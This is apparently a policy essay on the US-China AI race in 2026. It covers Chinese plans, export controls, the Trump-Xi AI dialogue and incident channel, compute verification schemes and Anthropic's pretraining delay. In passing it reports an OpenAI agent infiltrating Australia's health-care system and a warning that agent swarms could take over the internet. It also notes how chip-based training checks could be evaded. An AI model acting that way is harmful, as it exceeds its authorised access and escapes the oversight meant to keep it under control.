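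The drafters, however, mentioned AGI only briefly, writing at the end of a sentence about other kinds of AI that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. One reader of the LessWrong post replied that the Chinese term had appeared in AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" AI was a better translation. On that reading, the clause might refer to little more than AI that can handle many kinds of task.

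The plan contains a second, less noticed reference to general AI. Its list of brain science projects, translated by Euclera, includes a proposal to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Chinese officials are evidently interested in general AI, but they have not committed to one way of building it, and neither passage gives a date.

### What changed Chinese policy

The Chinese state pays for AI largely through its banks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announced commitment of 1 trillion yuan to AI and robotics as a sign that governments are becoming interested in advanced AI. The consultant Paul Triolo told DigiChina that several large banks began lending more to technology firms in March 2026, some aiming for growth of about 30 per cent. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the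 end of 2025. China has long directed credit to favoured industries, and lending to so many small firms is a poor way to pay for a single crash programme. Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese AI developers, has raised about $2 billion from investors, including its initial public offering. That is less than a sixth of what Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI.

China also began its drive to make advanced chips at home before the Biden administration's controls, setting up a national fund for its chip industry eight years earlier, in 2014. But the controls changed how officials approached it. Triolo notes that officials drafted the previous Five-Year Plan before the controls and treated chips as one part of ordinary modernisation. In the new plan they promised "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software.

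The controls also made China more careful with the chips it has. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that the state can do little more to speed up chip research, which is now an engineering problem, but it can stop local governments from building unneeded data centres and move companies onto shared cloud services. About 28 per cent of Chinese organisations use such services, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Schaefer attributes these policies to the American controls.

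China's chip policy is therefore its clearest response to the United States, and it is a response to export controls. A speech may still have affected how Beijing understood those controls. Jake Sullivan said in September 2022 that America must keep as large a lead as possible, which gave a motive for the controls imposed three weeks later. A Chinese official who remembered this would have had reason to treat the later sales of Nvidia chips under Trump as temporary. This is a guess, because no published Chinese document makes the argument.

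Aschenbrenner and others who expect AGI soon think it will take enormous numbers of chips in a few hands, so a good test of whether China is racing to AGI is whether it is concentrating its computing power. Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese government to do so. The Five-Year Plan does provide for a national computing network, but the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity and to lower costs for smaller firms. This spreads computing power out, whereas a Manhattan Project for AGI would take the best chips away from most users and give them to one team.

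However, in the AI Plus guidelines, the State Council asked for breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", and Triolo reports that the Five-Year Plan includes exploring such clusters. Developers need very large clusters to train the most powerful models. Also, a government that already controls a national network could redirect it faster than one starting from nothing.

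Military buying is harder to see. According to Janes, the defence publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the Chinese military's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned vehicles and networked information. The 2017 plan had already called for civilian and military researchers to share their results. In 2021 CSET researchers estimated from 2020 purchasing records that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was about twice what the Pentagon asked for in 2021, though the two totals probably cover different things. The Chinese purchases came well before the American speeches of 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear from the records whether earlier American military programmes prompted them.

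China's newest measure looks the most like American policy. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that companies have already released openly. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

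The ministry published the draft five weeks after the American advisory on distillation and almost five weeks after Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. Defining 23 technologies would probably take longer than that, so work on the draft likely began before either event. China had already used export controls during a dispute with Washington in August 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports while Trump was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business. The 2026 draft fits that pattern of answering American restrictions in kind. It withholds little in practice, since Chinese models spread mainly through open releases and online services, but it gives Beijing controls it could loosen in a negotiation.

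An American product may have alarmed Beijing more than any American speech or rule, much as Stalin reacted more strongly to the atomic bomb itself than to what Truman said about it. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese officials anxious about falling behind and about threats to the party's ideology and hold on power. They responded in part by regulating generative AI in 2023 to protect stability at home, which shows that speed was not their only concern.

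### A race that could make itself real

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case that the AI race story is false but could come true. He published his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction" in 2025 and revised it for a book in 2026. He starts from the premise that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he argues that almost everyone who promotes the stronger versions of the story is in the West, and that many of them benefit from it through investment or looser rules.

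He accepts that AI might at some point speed up AI research so much that the leader could make its lead permanent, but he disputes the claim that China is already competing for such a lead. In an article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is near and regard current methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough. They add that Xi and his colleagues have not made AGI a national priority, and that a major programme of economic reform adopted in 2024 led to a law protecting private companies and signalled looser state control, whereas a crash programme would have needed tighter control.

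Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that if Americans believe they are in a race, they will cut corners on safety and try to hold China back. Chinese leaders would then have reason to fear what America would do with a lead, and might start the crash programme that Americans had imagined. Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously racing but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. In June 2026, a group of British experts reached a similar view in an anthology announced in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the idea of an arms race is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

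Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a second danger, which exists even if nobody is racing. Some officials expect superintelligence soon and others consider it science fiction, so the two governments could misread each other badly. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held very different ideas of how destructive nuclear weapons were. A Chinese official who sees AI as something like electricity might buy chips or build a data centre without expecting to alarm anyone, but an American who believes AI could give one country a decisive advantage could see the same move as a bid to rule the world.

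The evidence from China supports only part of the argument that such claims are self-fulfilling. No published Chinese plan cites an American speech as the reason for a policy, and no known document resembles Beria's letter to Stalin. The argument is stronger if the effect was indirect. The belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate helped persuade Biden's officials to restrict chips, and the restrictions made China's drive for self-reliance more urgent. The belief could therefore have changed Chinese behaviour even if no Chinese official shared it.

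Even so, China's pursuit of self-reliance in chips does not show that it is racing to AGI, because it would want its own chips for phones, weapons and factories even without any interest in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, saw much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. China's draft export controls, published the same month, are a small step toward such control. An order to stop releasing the best models openly would be a larger one, because a government that expected a permanent advantage from AI would have little reason to let its companies give the technology away.

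### Two countries on different paths

Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy for part of the Biden administration, argues that the United States and China are competing but not running the same race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he divides the contest into four areas, where a lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over the technology other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons.

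American companies are ahead in models and much further ahead in computing power. By Kahl's figures, they control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. But for everyday work such as summarising documents or answering customers, the two countries' best models already differ only slightly. Chinese companies could therefore win many foreign customers with cheaper products and lead in applying AI to machines. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in some areas. He thinks Trump's decision to sell H200 chips to China makes this outcome more likely.

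Kahl's article weakens the claim that whoever wins AI wins, because it implies there is no single race to win. In an earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. Kahl still wants the United States to prepare for a longer competition rather than hold back, and to work with China on the risks both face.

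China may not have chosen its AI strategy entirely freely. The Council on Foreign Relations describes its emphasis on factories and machines as a different strategy "by choice or by necessity", and calls the Chinese argument that large language models are the wrong route partly self-serving. Companies that can't buy enough chips have good reason to say that chips matter less than Americans think. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* also doubts whether China has an advantage in spreading AI through its economy, despite the attention Beijing gives it. If China chose its strategy because it lacked chips, it might copy the American approach once it had them.

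### Evidence that Beijing competes for the frontier

Some Chinese companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have both described it as their mission and expect to reach it by making language models larger, according to American Affairs. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. American laboratories have the same goal and use the same method. Some prominent Chinese scientists disagree with the method, including Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Both think true AGI will have to act in the physical world. China's Five-Year Plan puts this "embodied" AI on the same level as nuclear fusion and quantum technology. Americans who look only for giant language models could miss a serious Chinese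 effort to build embodied AI.

The government has also begun to treat its AI experts as a strategic asset. Reports in 2025 said that officials had warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States, because American authorities might press them for secrets or hold them as bargaining chips. Beijing had grounds to fear such detentions, since Canada had held a Huawei executive from 2018 to 2021 on an American extradition request.

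In *The Great AI Game*, Johannes Späth (2026) of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs describes the AI race as real for the United States and China but an illusion for everyone else. He calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two countries because the best models, the most computing power and the most talented people will help decide which of them dominates the world. Other countries can manage with models that are good enough. But he also finds that openly released models have repeatedly closed the gap with the best ones within months. If that continues, whichever country gets ahead will have only a short lead. Späth says the pattern could end if the leading companies learn to protect their models from imitators.

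ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* summarises a different reply to Kahl, from people who expect AI to automate AI research. They argue that if such self-improvement decides the contest, factories and cheap open models hardly matter, and whoever starts it first wins. By the assessments ChinaTalk describes, China is not close to starting it. Someone who holds this view could therefore accept everything Kahl and Ó hÉigeartaigh say about Chinese plans and still want the United States to hurry. The disagreement is then about what AI will become, which Chinese policy documents cannot settle.

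The evidence suggests that Beijing wants its companies to be close to the frontier and independent of American suppliers, but has not concentrated state resources on reaching AGI first. That could change quickly, and outsiders might not know at once. Michael Kuiken, who proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, would argue that America therefore should not wait for proof. The same reasoning would have justified the American missile programme of 1961.

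### The complaint in Shanghai

The most direct evidence that American words affected a Chinese debate is still the complaint about the Action Plan's first line, which Samm Sacks relayed to Transformer from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The line plausibly hurt Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. American companies had cited the race with China to oppose safety rules at home, and a Chinese official who opposed new rules could now likewise quote the White House to show that the Americans were not slowing down.

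Official Chinese policy did not visibly turn against safety afterwards. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance that called for international solidarity to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. In February 2025, leading Chinese researchers and policy experts had launched, with government support, an association for AI safety as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in other countries. The Five-Year Plan includes research on interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their answers. The Wire China article mentions two decisions that did more obvious damage to cooperation. Western governments left Chinese institutions out of their network of safety institutes, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

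Any harm from the American wording would be hard for outsiders to see. It might take the form of a rule that officials never proposed, or a committee led by the wrong person. The complaint is therefore consistent with either a serious effect or no effect.

### Putin's large claim and Russia's small programme

On 1 September 2017, six weeks after China published its plan, President Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in a televised lesson that AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. Whoever became the leader in it, he said, "will become the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge as it shared nuclear technology, but few people outside Russia repeated that part. Three days later, Elon Musk wrote that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause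 of a third world war.

Putin's claim was stronger than anything in the Chinese plan, but the programme behind it was modest. Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019. Its main federal AI project had a budget of about 30 billion roubles (roughly $400 million) for 2021 to 2024, about 3 per cent of what Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the search company Yandex do most of the country's leading AI work. In 2024 Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil.

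Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made catching up harder. Western sanctions cut off the supply of advanced chips, and many software engineers left the country. Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, has said that the processors used to train AI were the hardest foreign hardware to replace. At the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

Putin spent more on the weapons he presented in March 2018 than on AI, and he had better reason to. Russia had decades of experience with missiles, and it could build a glider that could evade American defences without matching American industry. It did not have the chips or the money to follow his words about AI with a large programme.

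Nobody has shown that Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world changed what other governments did. It could not have influenced China's 2017 AI plan, which was already public. Americans have often quoted it as proof that their rivals see AI as a route to world power, but American policy has concentrated on China, which had companies that could compete. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles frightened Americans because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and outsiders could not see into its factories. Russia had no comparable achievement in AI, and other countries could easily find out how few advanced chips it had.

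## What now limits the AI race

No treaty limits how quickly the United States or China may develop AI. During 2026 their leaders agreed to hold talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and one American company postponed training its next model. But the strongest limits at the end of the year were a shortage of advanced chips in China and, in the United States, a shortage of grid connections and voters who had begun to reject data centres.

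### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry announcement on gov.cn. They also agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the visit and found that they meant different things by the term. The Americans emphasized practical deals, while the Chinese emphasized a doctrine for how the two powers should get along.

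The 2024 AI talks in Geneva, held under President Biden, had a similar mismatch. Chinese officials saw them largely as a way to steady the relationship, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the trade negotiators took over. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was because the trade teams already met often, and the talks will probably lean towards export controls as a result. The arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the same officials would have to keep the AI talks going.

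Before the September summit, American and Chinese security experts proposed red lines around nuclear systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. According to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), they were concerned that if an AI system interfered with one country's nuclear command network, its government might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked it.

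Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pursued the hotline. At talks the weekend before the summit, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive.

On 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump wrote on his social network that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Ghobrial (2026), in *AI arms race takes centre stage*, reads the post as opposition to any international framework of safeguards.

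The Chinese account of that day's talks only partly supports Trump's description of Beijing's position. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says the two countries may compete over AI but can cooperate even more. He says they should "not guard against each other" and should work together to prevent AI's misuse. But he did not ask for a limit on how capable AI may become, so the two governments may well have agreed not to set one.

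### One agreement, two texts

Both governments published the results at the end of the visit. The American version is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The Chinese version is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

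| Point | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Trump calls all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Most writers on AI reserve "super intelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who read the term in that usual sense could argue that the channel does not cover an accident with an ordinary model. The two governments have recorded different names for the subject, though they probably mean the same thing for now.

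The two governments also have not defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In the week of the summit, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated his country's health-care system. If an American AI agent did the same to Chinese hospitals, nothing published so far would require Washington to report it or set a deadline for doing so. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

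The channel therefore does not restrict what anyone builds. It can correct false beliefs, such as mistaking an accident for an attack, so it could interrupt the kind of spiral Van Evera describes, which starts from misperception. Each side has to trust the other to report honestly, because neither can check what the other leaves out.

Crisis lines between China and the United States have a poor record. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The line between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, has lasted much longer. It began as a teleprinter link, and operators at both ends tested it every hour. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the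 first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing similarly need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Chinese and American militaries have promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Michael Kratsios, Trump's White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

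### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the leaders there that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports of his next sentence differ. He vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026), but "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Only the first version would leave room for strict American rules.

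In the Chinese account of the two leaders' private meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against safety risks to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account contains no remark by Trump about AI and no mention of the dialogue or the incident channel.

The next day Bessent announced something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chooses its own target during a battle would break the first rule but not the second. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control and doesn't mention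 weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that idea has survived one change of president. But outsiders cannot check whether a country is following it, because a weapon that requires human approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update can remove the requirement.

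Bessent also said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance is a fragile basis for an agreement, because Trump's term ends in January 2029.

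### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

A limit on AI itself would need verification, and Roussel and colleagues cite its absence as one reason a moratorium might fail even if both governments wanted one. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, store anywhere and improve without any outward sign. Two laboratories with identical equipment can also produce models of very different ability.

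Inspectors could more easily monitor the hardware and electricity used to train a model. Companies train the most powerful models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 draws 150 megawatts, roughly the average use of 120,000 American homes, and is hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 chips could in principle do the same calculation in ten times as long, but it would draw only 15 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary factory.

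| What a rival could watch | What it would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, and output from factories closed to inspectors |
| Data centres, by satellite | Where large clusters are and how fast they are growing | What the chips inside are doing |
| Electricity use | The approximate size of a cluster | Clusters with their own generators, or next to heavy industry |
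| Training runs, through records on the chips | How much computing went into a model | Chips without the recording system, and runs split into small pieces |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use satellites and customs data without anyone's permission. Inspections require the suspected country's permission, and monitoring through the chips themselves requires rules about how manufacturers make them. As with missiles, the least intrusive methods provide the least information.

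Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out the most detailed plan for checking training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The developer would keep records of the whole training run. Inspectors could later take some chips, read the snapshots and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the recorded run produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

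This would let a country prove that it had kept to a limit without handing over its models. But the owner of a data centre physically controls the chips and has years to tamper with them. The plan also works best if rules apply to the computing used in training, which has become a weaker guide to a model's ability. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, and a company that distils a rival's model can skip much of the work.

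A simpler proposal would check only where chips are. A chip would answer a signal from a trusted computer, and the delay would show how far away it could be. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could expose smuggling, but not what the chip is computing. American officials see such features as verification, but Beijing sees them as spying, much as Stalin saw foreign inspection in 1946. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed location tracking, China's government summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip had a "back door".

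Detection would also have to be quick, because a country with idle data centres could resume training within days. Building a new missile silo took many months, which gave the other side time to respond. None of the 2026 agreements provides for any of these checks.

### Company pauses

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that his company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using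 each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

The delay binds only one company, which is continuing smaller-scale research. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how AI research speeds up, but a small figure is plausible because several other companies are working on the same problems and have not stopped.

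Outsiders cannot directly confirm that Anthropic has stopped pretraining, and the company can end the delay whenever it likes. It has changed such promises before. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and new shareholders may be less patient with delays.

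A voluntary pause could still set an example. If a leading company can stop for six weeks without losing its customers, its rivals will find it harder to say that stopping is impossible. Amodei had been calling for an industry-wide slowdown since September, when he warned the UN Security Council that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could "take over the entire internet".

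### Voters, Congress and the power grid

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and few based their votes on the race with China.

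Unlike the summits, these local measures are binding. A developer who ignores one can end up in court, neighbours can see whether anyone is building, and the rule stays in force regardless of relations with Beijing. But each measure covers only one place, and a company can build in the next county or abroad. Local opposition is therefore likely to raise costs and delay construction without stopping it.

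The power grid is a wider constraint. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. It also reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are holding back growth, and that the grids in Texas and Northern Virginia cannot support all the projects planned there. Computing power is still growing quickly despite these limits.

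Shortages affect the two rivals differently. China has expanded its grid much faster than the United States, but it lacks advanced chips. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy, that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while the country built up its own industry, and that China was probably many years behind. He has a reason to play down China's progress, since he is defending the U.S. export controls. Those controls are the only serious limit a government has imposed on the race, and they restrict its rival.

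The new Congress could impose a limit at home. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. A subpoena can force a company to show legislators its safety tests, which no foreign government can do. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but it would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. In September Trump called AI executives' requests for regulation a "hoax" and said the country needed only a strong president.

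### Does restraint only help the follower?

The usual objection to all such limits is that they hold back the leading country and help the one behind. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which said that an American moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call for a ban. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in their own model where a cautious leader pauses and its rival uses the time to catch up.

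American estimates have put Chinese models three to eight months behind, so a six-week halt by every American laboratory would use up between a sixth and half of that lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. They might slow down, though. If the American security agencies are right that Chinese firms rely on distilling American models, a pause in releasing new models would leave those firms with less to copy. Evidence of Chinese copying therefore weakens the argument against slowing down, although the people who stress it most are often those who most oppose a slowdown.

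This reply is weaker for a long pause, because Chinese companies also do original work and would use the time to develop their own methods. If AI soon does most AI research, a few months could matter far more than they do now, and a country that stopped at that point might never regain its lead. A short delay well before then would set a country back much less, but nobody can be sure how close that point is.

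Some limits, such as an incident channel or keeping a human in charge of nuclear launches, do not slow American companies. Funding ways to check chips and training runs would slow them very little, and it would let a later president offer China a mutual halt without having to trust its word. The objection that limits slow the leader is strongest against a long unilateral halt, which neither Anthropic nor any government has proposed.
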